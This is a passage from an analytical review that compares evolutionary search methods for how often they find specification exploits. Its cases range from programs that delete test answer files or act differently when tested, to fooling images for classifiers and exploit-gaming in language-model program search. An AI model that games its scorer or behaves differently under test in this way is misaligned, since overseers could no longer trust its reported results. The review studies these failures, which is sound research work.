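| No written score | 1 | Self-copying programs |
| Not clear from the account | 3 | Cheney's soft robots, networks that learn which food is safe, robots in the video game NERO |

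The table has no cases from novelty search. Some entries in the first row are inferences, because an account that describes only a score doesn't always name the algorithm. Two cases are also doubtful as exploits. One is the disabled gripper, and the other is an arm that reached its target by whipping its elbow to swing itself around after a bug had disabled its main motor. The arm did what its designers wanted, though in an odd way. Without these two cases, the count is nine projects for objective-driven search and none for novelty search, which looks like overwhelming evidence that objective-driven search finds more exploits.

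It isn't, because the number of published stories depends on three things:

stories = n × p × s

Here n is the number of runs that researchers have carried out with a given kind of search, p is the chance that a run finds an exploit, and s is the chance that the exploit ends up in the collection. Only p matters for comparing the algorithms, and the collection reports only the product. (This treats each story as the result of one run, which is a simplification.)

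Even if s is the same for both kinds of search, the original ten-to-one tally is compatible with either kind being more likely to find an exploit, or with no difference. If researchers have carried out ten objective-driven runs for every MAP-Elites run, the two kinds of run are equally likely to find one. If the ratio of runs is 100 to one, a MAP-Elites run is ten times as likely to find one. If it is two to one, an objective-driven run is five times as likely.

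Nobody knows the real ratio, but far more runs must have used objective-driven search than novelty search. Lehman and colleagues say that choosing a score to reflect the goal is the most common approach to practical problems. Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search only in 2008, so at least four of the ten projects in the first row, which date from the 1990s, could not have used it. The number of novelty search runs that could have produced a story may be very small, so a count of zero is weak evidence.

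The chance s of reaching the collection is also unlikely to be equal. The organisers sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution and chose 32 stories from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. They wanted surprising stories, and they define surprise as an outcome that differs greatly from what the researcher expected, so an exploit that researchers expected had little chance of being included. The collection doesn't describe the rejected submissions, so we can't tell whether they involved the same mixture of algorithms.

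Researchers also have to notice an exploit before they can submit it. In objective-driven search, a successful exploit tends to become the best candidate, which researchers are most likely to watch. MAP-Elites produces thousands of candidates, and the six-legged robot's archive held about 13,000 gaits, so an exploit could go unseen. That would make s smaller for MAP-Elites. The elbow-walking gait suggests the opposite, because it filled a cell defined by the descriptor that the team expected to stay empty, and they noticed it immediately. Researchers who use MAP-Elites may also expect strange behaviour and be less surprised by it.

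It is also unclear what should count as one exploit. GenProg, an algorithm for repairing faulty programs, selected candidates by the number of tests they passed. In one experiment, the test compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted those files, and the test then gave perfect scores to every candidate in that generation, although only one had done anything new. GenProg also produced a sorting program that always returned an empty list, which the test accepted as sorted, and programs that slept forever to stay within a limit on processor use. The table counts all of this as one project, but counting three exploits would be just as reasonable.

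The stories provide even less evidence about which search finds exploits sooner. Robert Feldt's 1997 work on aircraft braking is one of the few that give any indication of time. He expected his search to need many generations to find a control program that would stop a plane smoothly on an aircraft carrier, but it produced nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The programs applied so much force that the number became too large for the simulator to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator treated as no stress on the plane or pilot. Objective-driven search can therefore find an exploit very quickly, but without a matching run of novelty search or MAP-Elites, we can't tell whether the choice of algorithm made it quick.

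The self-copying programs show that an exploit can arise without a search that ranks candidates by a written score. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received them. When he changed the inputs to match the normal environment, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. The programs were competing to reproduce, and his filter gave an advantage to any that behaved differently when tested. A diversity-driven search that filters its candidates might have a similar weakness, though this case gives no estimate of how often.

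Papers usually report the final, successful experiment, and by then the researchers have often fixed the loophole and discarded the runs that exposed it. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers to find out how often their algorithms surprise them. The survey would help with the missing denominator if it also asked how many times they had run each algorithm and how many results they had inspected, though the answers would depend on memory.

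## Images that fool a classifier: MAP-Elites against separate searches

Research on image classifiers comes closer to a direct test than the work on robots and Atari games, because researchers ran both MAP-Elites and objective-driven search on the same exploitable score. A classifier is a neural network that receives a picture and gives each class on a fixed list a confidence between 0 and 1. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to evolve pictures that a classifier would label with high confidence. Many of the results looked like static or abstract patterns, yet the classifier labeled them as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The researchers also ran separate objective-driven searches, each aimed at a single class.

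The proxy score is the classifier's confidence, and the intended objective is a picture that a person would recognise. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures and were not trying to fool the classifier, so an unrecognisable picture that the classifier labels with high confidence is an exploit.

### How the pictures evolved

The main target was AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs to recognize 1,000 classes. Its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. The other target was LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with an error rate below 1%.

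The search stored pictures in one of two ways. The direct encoding gives every pixel its own numbers, so a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels needs 196,608 numbers, and the search starts from random noise. The indirect encoding is a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, and the program runs it once per pixel to draw the picture. One mutation to the network can therefore change the whole picture, and functions in the network such as sine waves tend to produce symmetry and repetition.

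The indirect encoding can produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred some by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label for a picture was often related to the name a visitor had given it. So the search could have found legitimate solutions, at least for some classes.

Nguyen and colleagues gave MAP-Elites one archive cell per class:

```
archive ← one cell for each of the 1,000 classes
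repeat until the budget is spent:
    parent ← a picture from the archive, chosen at random
    child  ← a mutated copy of the parent
    run the classifier on the child to get p₁, p₂, …, p₁₀₀₀
    for each class i:
        if pᵢ beats the score of the picture in cell i:
            the child takes cell i
```

This version of MAP-Elites differs from the usual one in that each cell has its own score and a child can take several cells at once. It is effectively a set of 1,000 objective-driven searches that share their pictures. Comparing it with separate searches tests whether sharing helps, but gives little evidence about the effect of rewarding difference for its own sake. The experiment did not include novelty search.

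The archive still has to become diverse as its scores rise. A picture's confidences across all classes add up to 1, so a picture that scores above 50% for one class must score below 50% for every other. One picture may fill hundreds of cells early on, but once the picture in every cell scores above 50%, no two cells can hold the same one.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
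|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The AlexNet figures come from five runs with each encoding. A median confidence of 88% is about what AlexNet gives to real photographs. The direct encoding had a low median, but it still produced pictures that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes. On digits, every run with the direct encoding took fewer than 50 generations to find unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labelled as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence.

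With the same algorithm and classifier, the encoding had a very large effect on how quickly high scores appeared. We would therefore learn almost nothing about two algorithms by comparing them with different encodings. The digits also look too easy for such a comparison, much like the energy maze.

These exploits work because a classifier only has to tell classes apart. The evolved baseball had red stitching on a white background, and the evolved remote control had a grid of buttons, but neither picture had the overall shape of the object. Many pictures repeated one such feature. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, the classifier's confidence often fell a little, which suggests that the repetition itself raised the score.

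### Did sharing beat separate searches?

Nguyen and colleagues address this comparison in one sentence. They chose MAP-Elites because it takes less computation, and they report that single-target evolution would not have changed their results ("data not shown"). The same three researchers revisited the question in a 2015 paper on what they called innovation engines, which combine a diversity-driven search with a neural network that judges what the search produces. Mouret and Clune report that, in that work, MAP-Elites found higher-scoring solutions in each cell than a separate search for that cell did.

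The two statements can both be true. Separate searches may also produce unrecognisable pictures that the classifier labels with high confidence, but score somewhat lower or take longer. That would leave the 2014 conclusions unchanged. Neither statement gives the size of the difference, and how the follow-up divided the budget matters a lot.

Running the classifier once gives confidences for all 1,000 classes. A separate search for starfish uses only one of them, whereas MAP-Elites compares all of them with its archive. MAP-Elites with a budget of B evaluations could fairly be compared with 1,000 separate searches that get B/1,000 evaluations each, so that both sides use the same total, or with 1,000 searches that get B each and together use 1,000 times as much. If MAP-Elites won the first comparison, it would mean that sharing the classifier's results across classes saves evaluations. Winning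 the second would be much more impressive, because it would mean that a search for starfish does better by working mostly on other classes. Mouret and Clune don't specify in their summary which comparison was used.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017) used the same kind of control for wing shapes in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*. They ran CMA-ES, a standard objective-driven optimiser, separately in each cell of a map of wing cross-sections. Their own algorithm, SAIL, combines MAP-Elites with a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested designs. SAIL found designs about as good as those from CMA-ES in every cell, using only as many evaluations as CMA-ES needed to find a near-optimal design in one. Most of this saving seems to come from the predictive model and probably little from the shared archive,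 because ordinary MAP-Elites did worse than SAIL in each cell even with several orders of magnitude more evaluations.

Objective-driven search can also find these exploits without an archive, so a diversity-driven search is not necessary to find them. Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which calculates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's confidence in a chosen class, then adjusts the pixels to increase it. It reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable pictures. Unlike evolution, gradient ascent needs access to the inside of the classifier, so its speed can't be used to judge MAP-Elites.

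### Pictures as stepping stones

Mouret and Clune attribute the advantage of a shared archive to what they call goal switching, in which the best route to a solution for one cell may start from a solution in a distant cell. Suppose a picture of an orange blob on a blue background gets 30% confidence as a goldfish and takes the goldfish cell. A mutation then stretches the blob into five arms, and the child gets 40% confidence as a starfish. A separate search for starfish might have discarded the blob before it had arms, because it scored poorly as a starfish.

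Within a single run, the 2014 pictures for three kinds of lizard looked alike, and so did those for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Other runs found different patterns for the same animals. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the likeness within a run to shared ancestry.

A later project on evolved sounds counted goal switches, meaning new champions (new occupants of a cell) whose parent was the champion of another class. Its University of Oslo summary gives the corresponding figure for the earlier image experiments as 17.9% of new champions. That seems modest for a mechanism that is supposed to explain why sharing works, and a rough calculation makes it look weaker still. With 1,000 full cells and random choice of parents, the starfish champion is the parent of about one child in 1,000. Yet about 82% of new champions come from a parent in their own class. This means that a child of the starfish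 champion is roughly 4,600 times as likely to become the next starfish champion as a child of some other champion:

(0.821 / 1) ÷ (0.179 / 999) ≈ 4,600

(The calculation ignores the early part of a run, when one picture can hold many cells.)

Even so, goal switching could help if the total budgets are equal. A separate starfish search with a thousandth of the budget tries about as many children of starfish champions as MAP-Elites does. Within the same total budget, MAP-Elites also tests the other 999 of every 1,000 children against the starfish class, and these provide about 22 more new champions for every 100 that come from within the class. If each separate search gets the full budget instead, it tries 1,000 times as many children of its own champion, and 22 extra improvements per 100 can hardly make up for that. But if a separate search gets stuck, even one goal switch could help more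 than any number of further attempts. So whether sharing beats separate searches with full budgets depends on how deceptive the classes are, much as it did in the mazes.

In *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines*, Lehman, Risi and Clune test more directly whether stepping stones help. They evolved three-dimensional objects, rendered each from six angles, and multiplied the classifier's six confidences in a class to get the object's score for that class. Narrow classes such as particular dog breeds had been difficult in the picture experiments, so they added cells for broader categories. An object's score in one of these cells is the sum of its scores for the classes the cell covers, so the archive can keep an object that looks vaguely like a dog before it looks like any one breed. In ten runs of 70,000 evaluations, the extra cells significantly improved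 average confidence, but choosing parents less often from cells that had stopped producing improvements helped more.

That is decent evidence that some routes to a high score pass through other classes. But Lehman, Risi and Clune did not run separate searches, so the result only compares one shared archive with another. Stepping stones should help a search reach legitimate pictures as much as exploits, since the archive stores whatever scores highest.

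### A later comparison with sounds

The sound project did include objective-driven runs. In *Towards Sound Innovation Engines Using Pattern-Producing Networks and Audio Graphs*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues evolved synthesiser sounds. YAMNet, an existing sound classifier, scored them, and MAP-Elites kept the best sound for each class. According to the University of Oslo summary, each class had about 34 new champions per run on average, of which 63.2% were goal switches. Sounds crossed between classes far more often than pictures had.

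The researchers then picked ten classes and ran a separate search devoted to each. These searches scored about as well as MAP-Elites and sometimes better, although MAP-Elites should have won easily if frequent goal switching made a shared archive better. However, the separate searches' scores varied a lot, and the networks that generated their sounds were much more complex. The researchers suggest that the narrow choice of classes may explain the unexpectedly high scores.

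Ten classes is a small sample, and sounds may differ from images. But this is the only one of these comparisons with even a rough account of how the separate searches scored, and it doesn't support the cell-by-cell advantage that Mouret and Clune reported. It fits the budget calculation above better, since a search that spends its whole budget on one class can do without help from the others unless it gets stuck. The number of goal switches seems to be a poor guide to how much a shared archive helps.

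### High confidence does not always mean an exploit

All these comparisons are of confidence scores, but a high-scoring picture is an exploit only if it doesn't resemble its class. Nguyen and colleagues mention several evolved pictures that did resemble their class, including a chain-link fence, a bagel, a strawberry and a ski mask, and a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming accepted some of the evolved pictures. If a search produces a picture that looks like a bagel and the classifier is 99% confident that it is one, the search has done what the researchers wanted. So if MAP-Elites reaches higher confidence than separate searches, it may have found more exploits or more pictures that resemble their class.

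MAP-Elites could reach high confidence in more classes than separate searches and still find fewer exploits. In an invented example, MAP-Elites reaches 99% confidence in 600 classes and people recognise 150 of the pictures, which leaves 450 exploits. Separate searches reach 99% in 500 classes and people recognise 20 of the pictures, which leaves 480.

Lehman, Risi and Clune did have people judge the three-dimensional objects, asking 23 volunteers 20 questions each. Each question named a class and showed three images to rank by resemblance to it: an evolved object with more than 95% confidence for that class, one with about 20%, and one with high confidence for a different class. The volunteers ranked both objects evolved for the named class significantly higher than the third, which the group as a whole never ranked first.

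This shows that confidence is related to what people see, but it can't be used to count exploits. An object can look more like a banana than two other objects do without looking much like one. The volunteers also knew the class name, and Nguyen and colleagues noticed with their own pictures that people who know the label can often find the features the classifier responded to, though they would not have come up with the label themselves. The questions covered only 20 classes, all ones where evolution had reached high confidence.

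Researchers could answer part of the question by relabelling the old pictures. They could mix high-confidence pictures from MAP-Elites and from separate searches, hide which search made each one, and ask people to name what they see. This would give the share of classes in which each search ended on an exploit, but not the time to first exploit, which requires a log of every candidate. Counting cells would not give the number of distinct exploits either, because the three lizard pictures from one run may all use the same exploit, and several runs may have found different exploits for one class.

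A second classifier could flag many exploits without human judges, but it would miss the many pictures that fool both classifiers. When Nguyen and colleagues showed AlexNet the pictures they had evolved for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, AlexNet gave only 20.7% of them the same top label. Between two copies of the same ImageNet classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, about 64% of the pictures kept their label. When the score was the average confidence of three different networks, evolution still found pictures with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

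### How far the results depend on old classifiers

AlexNet and GoogLeNet are very weak by present standards, and a literature search found no repeat of the comparison on a recent image classifier. The original experiments show that exploits are much easier to find in some classifiers than in others. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images added as a new class, then evolved images against the retrained network. Its median confidence in the evolved images was 11.7%, down from 88.1% before retraining. Retraining did not work for digits, where evolved images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds.

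Retraining succeeded with AlexNet, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the class for fooling pictures. It seems to have learned to detect the indirect encoding, which blocks legitimate solutions along with exploits. A modern classifier might close some loopholes without that side effect, which would probably make exploits rarer for every kind of search. The old results don't show whether it would change which kind finds them first.

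### A recent case of MAP-Elites fooling its scorer

*AI Finds A Way* includes a newer example in which a model supplied the score for MAP-Elites. This sequel to the 2018 collection has 26 anecdotes drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers, including 16 previously unpublished first-hand accounts. It mostly covers surprises that arose while researchers were working on something else, rather than tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. It describes models trained with reinforcement learning, which is objective-driven, as "exceptionally prone" to exploiting their objectives. Because the stories in both collections were selected, they can't show how often different algorithms find exploits.

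In the MAP-Elites case, the archive kept filling with items that fooled the model scoring them until the researchers replaced the score with a judge that compared items with one another. A comparison may be harder to fool because an item can no longer win a cell through an inflated score alone, though a judge can also misjudge some kinds of items.

The case also shows how a trick that exploits a single flaw could spread through an archive. If the trick raises the score for any kind of item, it can win in every cell. Goal switching would help it spread, because a child that inherits the trick and lands in another cell will often beat an occupant without it. A full archive of fooling items could then come from one exploit or from hundreds of different ones. The researchers ran no objective-driven search against the same scoring model. Such a search would have faced the same flaw and might have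 found it sooner.

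## Searching for faults in software and trained policies

Software testers also have to choose between kinds of search. They want inputs that make a program fail, but there are far too many to try them all, so an algorithm picks which ones to run. Unlike the robot and Atari stories, the better experiments in this field give every method the same number of tests and several runs, and use an automatic rule, called an oracle, that marks each test as passed or failed. For a walking robot, the oracle might record a failure whenever the robot's body touches the ground. Researchers can then count the failures each method finds in the same number of tests, without relying on someone to notice odd behavior.

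Testers also have reasons to expect diversity to help. *A Novelty Search Approach for Automatic Test Data Generation* (Boussaa, Barais and colleagues, 2015) repeats an old argument that failing inputs tend to lie close together. If a test passes, nearby inputs will probably pass too, so the next test should use an input farther away. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) adds that a search guided by a score may find all its solutions in a small part of the input space.

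Boussaa and colleagues believed they were the first to use novelty search to generate test data. They measured novelty by the distance between a program's inputs, whereas the maze experiments had compared what the robots did. Two very different inputs can make a program do the same thing, so distance between inputs is a weaker guide to new behaviour. Boussaa and colleagues left the comparison with objective-driven and random search for future work.

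### More diverse tests, but no count of faults

Marculescu, Feldt and Torkar (2016), in *Using exploration focused techniques to augment search-based software testing*, compared exploring algorithms with an objective-based testing tool they had already evaluated in industry. They worried that an incomplete or wrong objective could steer the tool away from useful tests. According to Feldt and Poulding (2017), in *Searching for test data with feature diversity*, the exploring algorithms were novelty search and MAP-Elites. These covered a larger area of the behaviour space than the objective-based algorithm, which had typically missed more than 80% of the candidates they proposed. The exploring algorithms' results were still more diverse when computing resources were limited.

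The abstract reports coverage and diversity but no count of faults, so the result doesn't establish that the extra candidates exposed any. The 80% figure also leaves out regions that only the objective-based algorithm covered. Suppose that algorithm covers 100 regions, the exploring one covers 500, and they have 60 in common. Then 88% of the exploring algorithm's regions are new, but it has missed 40 that the other one covered. If the only fault is in one of those 40, only the objective-based algorithm finds it, even though its search is less diverse.

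Later work has also often measured only coverage. Feldt and Poulding generated arithmetic expressions that varied in length and number of digits, and counted how many combinations of the two each method produced. A hill-climbing search that moved towards rare combinations produced 651 of 1,152 in its best long run, but random sampling that repeatedly reset its parameters reached similar levels. They didn't run any program on the expressions, so they couldn't count faults.

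*Combining Neuroevolution with the Search for Novelty* (2024) added novelty as a secondary criterion to an objective-driven tester for computer games and measured how much of each game's code the tests executed. Average coverage rose from 79.52% to 82.73% in one game and from 45.79% to 47.99% in another. Many conditions in the first game compare two pieces of text, which gives the search no gradient to follow, and novelty helped it choose between candidates with similar scores. These gains are small, and a test can execute code without finding the faults in it.

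### Faults in three trained policies

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* counts faults in policies, which are trained programs that choose an agent's next action. Quentin Mazouni and his colleagues kept each policy fixed and searched for starting situations in which it failed.

| Task | What the search varied | What counted as a failure | Behaviour descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
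| Lunar Lander | The initial push on a spacecraft | Crashing or leaving the screen | Horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground |
| Bipedal Walker | The type of each of 15 obstacles | The robot's body hitting the ground | Average distance from the goal and average body angle |
| Taxi | Positions of the taxi, the passenger and the destination | An illegal action or a collision | Number of actions before pick-up and from there to drop-off |

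They compared MAP-Elites, novelty search, random testing and MDPFuzz. MDPFuzz is an existing tool that mutates earlier tests and keeps those that lead the policy through unfamiliar sequences of states. Each method had 5,000 tests per run and ten runs per task. MAP-Elites used a grid of 2,500 cells and kept the test with the lowest reward in each cell, because a low reward suggests the policy is doing badly. The next table gives the number of distinct failing inputs each method found, compared with random testing.

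| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Up to 206% more | Up to 152% more | About the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | Up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

The methods ranked differently on each task. Novelty search came first on Bipedal Walker and second on Lunar Lander, but on Taxi it did worse than picking tests at random. Its results also varied the most from run to run. MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on every task.

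The choice of descriptor mattered about as much as the choice of task. The researchers repeated the Bipedal Walker experiment on the same policy with other pairs of measures describing the robot's movements, four pairs in all. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more faults than random testing. Novelty search found 90% more than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another.

Coverage poorly predicted how many faults a method found. On both Bipedal Walker and Taxi, novelty search filled about as many cells as random testing, yet it found many more faults on one and fewer on the other. This is a problem for studies that report only coverage, including the comparison by Marculescu and colleagues, because a wider spread of tests may not reveal more faults.

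How diverse the faults were depends on the measure. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, and novelty search in 138% more, though these leads appeared only after about 2,000 tests. There was no clear difference in the other two tasks. But the final states of the Lunar Lander failures were up to 30% closer together in the two diversity-driven searches than in random testing. The researchers' interpretation is that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places and then kept hitting the same edge of the landscape, which could be counted as dozens of faults or as one.

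None of the four methods simply searched for the lowest reward, so the results don't show how MAP-Elites or novelty search compares with objective-driven search. They are good evidence of how the two compare with each other and with chance.

### An objective-driven opponent

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) made that comparison using a robot arm that helps a person reach for a bottle. The person steers with a joystick, and the robot infers which bottle they want and moves towards it. The search varied the bottles' positions and five deviations in a simulated user's path. Trials scored higher the longer the robot took to reach the right bottle, and a trial that reached the ten-second limit counted as a failure.

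Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites and random sampling with CMA-ES, the objective-driven optimiser that Gaier and colleagues used on wings. CMA-ES searched for the slowest trials, with restarts and a large step size to encourage it to explore. Each method had 10,000 trials per run and five runs with each of three behaviour spaces.

They report coverage and a "QD-score", which adds up the times in all the filled cells. Dividing that total by the number of filled cells gives the approximate average time per cell:

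| Behaviour space | Random sampling | CMA-ES | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between two bottles; user's rationality | 22.3% filled, 6.2 s | 24.8% filled, 7.3 s | 62.8% filled, 6.4 s |
| Distance between two bottles; deviation from the best path | 48.4% filled, 6.4 s | 38.9% filled, 7.6 s | 63.0% filled, 7.1 s |
| Distance to the nearest other bottle, out of three; deviation from the best path | 41.9% filled, 7.2 s | 34.5% filled, 8.4 s | 57.4% filled, 7.8 s |

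MAP-Elites filled far more cells than CMA-ES, but in all three cases the robot was slower on average in the cells that CMA-ES filled. One would expect this if objective-driven search concentrates on the region where the robot does badly. MAP-Elites also fills cells where the bottles are far apart and the user steers almost perfectly, and there may be no way to make the robot slow there.

Neither figure is a count of failures. A trial in which the robot succeeds after nine seconds adds almost as much to the QD-score as one in which it never succeeds. MAP-Elites is also built to increase the QD-score, so a higher score is weak evidence of which method found the first failure sooner. Fontaine and Nikolaidis weren't very interested in that comparison. They consider the most damaging scenario easy to find and unlikely to happen in practice.

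One failure in the MAP-Elites archive surprised the researchers. When one bottle was directly behind the other, the robot stopped at the front bottle even if the user steered almost perfectly towards the back one. This was partly due to the cost function the robot minimised, which was constant at a distance but fell close to an object. This drop made the robot overestimate the probability that the nearer bottle was the right one. When the researchers removed the drop, the robot reached the correct bottle.

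That comes close to a specification exploit, because the robot followed a written measure and failed the person it was supposed to help, but it isn't a clear case. The paper doesn't report whether the stuck robot achieved a low value on its cost function, and the simulated user contributed to the failure by pushing the joystick more gently near each point on the path. A user who pushed as hard as possible could get the robot moving again. Still, a search for failures can evidently lead researchers back to a badly written objective if they investigate why the system failed.

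Researchers have used similar methods to test image classifiers and self-driving cars. *DeepHyperion* (2021) describes a tester that uses MAP-Elites to sort inputs into cells by features such as the boldness of a handwritten digit, and keeps the input that the system handles worst in each cell. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, reports that an improved version was more effective than leading testing tools at producing failures with highly diverse features. The tools may also differ in how they represent and mutate inputs, so the MAP-Elites archive may explain only part of the advantage.

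*TESTNAV* (2026) compares ways of searching for distortions to a system's inputs that best trade off damaging performance against staying faithful to the original input. In a case with many such trade-offs, a search that preserved diversity scored 0.704 on the area under its recall curve, which measures how many of them it found and how early. A greedy search on a single combined score got 0.557, barely above the 0.510 for random search. This is an advantage over objective-driven search, but the diverse search was selecting for these trade-offs, so it wouldn't necessarily find more outright failures.

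A literature search found no testing study that gave failure counts for novelty search, MAP-Elites and an objective-driven search on the same system.

### Time to the first failure

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) measure how many tests a method needs to find its first failure, the equivalent of time to first exploit. They argue that searches guided by reward work poorly on well-trained agents. In Cart Pole, where the agent has to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, every successful test earns the same reward. A test that nearly fails therefore scores the same as an easy success, so the reward can't guide the search towards failures.

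Prior Random Testing places each new test in a sparsely tested part of the input space and gives priority to situations a person would expect to be difficult, such as a cart that starts at high speed. It doesn't use the reward. On average, it needed less than half as many tests as random testing to find a failure. It was also among the best of the methods compared, which included fuzzing and search-based testers.

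This supports the idea that spreading out the search can quickly reach a first failure when the score is flat. But the method also uses human knowledge about where failures are likely, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The method doesn't use a behaviour descriptor, which makes it closer to the proposal by Boussaa and colleagues than to novelty search in a maze.

The score could also be flat around an exploit. A program's score might not improve as it gets closer to triggering a bug, then jump by a huge amount once it does. Objective-driven search would have no more guidance there than in Cart Pole. With Krcah's towers, by contrast, every extra block improved the score, and nothing in these results suggests that searching more widely would have found them sooner.

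### Looking for failures and meeting them by accident

A tester's search varies the situation and keeps the policy fixed, whereas a search that runs into a specification exploit usually varies the behaviour in a fixed environment. MAP-Elites can be used for either. Cully and colleagues used it to evolve gaits for a six-legged robot, while *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) uses it to create terrain that tests one existing controller. Falls are the intended result of that terrain search, but they were an unwanted by-product for Sims, who was trying to evolve creatures that walked.

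In the experiments by Mazouni and colleagues, MAP-Elites selected for low rewards, which directed the search towards failures but away from exploits, because exploits earn high rewards. If a spacecraft had found a way to collect reward without landing, the search would have counted that as good performance and replaced it with a lower-reward one from the same cell. Anyone using such a tester to look for exploits would have to replace the reward with a measure of the intended objective.

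In an ordinary search for good designs, a rising proxy score can lead to either an exploit or a legitimate solution, so it is a less specific guide to exploits than a falling reward is to failures. The steady lead of MAP-Elites over random testing could therefore be smaller for exploits, and it might disappear if legitimate solutions are much easier to reach. Novelty search ignores the score in both settings, so this difference affects it less, but its results also varied most between tasks.

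A search for faults can itself produce specification exploits. Fontaine and Nikolaidis give the example of a user who steadily pushes the joystick in the wrong direction. The robot then takes as long as possible, so the scenario gets the highest score, but it reveals hardly anything useful about the robot. They remark that such scenarios are easy to find, which suggests that objective-driven search would quickly reach this exploit of the tester's score. Their experiment couldn't measure this, because the simulated user always aimed for the right bottle and could stray from the straight path by at most five centimetres at each of the five points.

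The researchers also replayed failing trials to check that the simulator hadn't caused the failures. A trial that scored well because of a simulator bug would have been another exploit, like the jumpers that Sims's collision bug threw into the air. Testers remove such trials before counting real failures, so published counts can leave out the cases that would help answer the question about exploits. Search can also exploit errors in surrogate models. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) uses a neural network to predict how a scenario will turn out, then runs promising scenarios in the real simulator. Comparing the two results would show where the search had found a high predicted score that was wrong, and researchers could count those cases instead of only correcting the model.

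Another difference is that exploits rarely have an oracle to label them automatically. A result such as "30% more than random testing" is also meaningful only when failures are fairly common. Exploits may be so rare that random sampling finds none in 5,000 attempts, which leaves no baseline for calculating a percentage. Testers' methods for estimating how many faults they have missed could also help count exploits, but someone would still have to label the exploits already found.

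So neither the sizes of the gains nor the ranking of the algorithms carries over to exploits. The effect of the descriptor probably does, because novelty search breeds from the same candidates whether or not they are later classed as exploits. A comparison that used only one descriptor could therefore make novelty search look excellent or useless at finding exploits. The weak link between coverage and faults should also carry over, because two algorithms can visit the same number of cells but run their tests in quite different places within them. Random sampling also belongs in any comparison of exploits, since it beat novelty search on Taxi even though searching for failures ought to have been easier than finding them by chance.

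## Program search with language models: exploits counted after the fact

Evolutionary search can now mutate computer programs by prompting a language model to improve them, instead of changing them at random. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a well-known example, and OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it. People who run these searches want good programs and come across exploits by accident, as Sims did, so this setting is closer to the original question than the search for software faults. The searches can also leave detailed logs, and a few groups have gone back through their results to look for exploits.

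### How the loop works

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) divides the loop into five steps: choosing a parent, writing a prompt, calling the model, evaluating the result and storing it.

```
archive ← one or more starting programs, with their scores
repeat until the budget is spent:
    parent  ← a program from the archive, chosen partly by score
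    prompt  ← task description + parent's code
              (+ other programs from the archive)
    child   ← the language model's edited version of the parent
    score   ← the evaluator's result from running the child
    archive ← archive + child, if it qualifies
```

The evaluator's result is the proxy score. Systems differ in what the archive keeps and how they choose parents from it. AlphaEvolve combines MAP-Elites with islands, which are separate populations that evolve side by side and occasionally exchange their best programs. The islands are meant to keep the search from settling too early on one high-scoring program, as a single population can. This search selects for high scores but also protects some diversity, so it falls between objective-driven search and plain MAP-Elites.

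Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one exploit can spread through the population by inheritance, just as a trick that fools a scoring model could spread in MAP-Elites. To prevent this, their system, Vesper, uses a second language-model agent to read each new program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

The researchers compared Vesper, which uses islands without MAP-Elites, with OpenEvolve on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. Each system got 40 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MAP-Elites, because Vesper's model can also run and debug its own code, look up earlier attempts and benefit from the exploit check.

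### An audit of 600 runs

The largest count of exploits comes from Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They mainly wanted to know whether evolutionary search is worth its cost. They studied three methods that keep an archive: OpenEvolve, EvoX (which evolves its own rule for choosing parents) and AdaEvolve (an adaptive variant). They ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, for a total of 600 runs of 200 iterations each. For comparison, they had the model write 8,000 independent programs per task, each from the task description alone.

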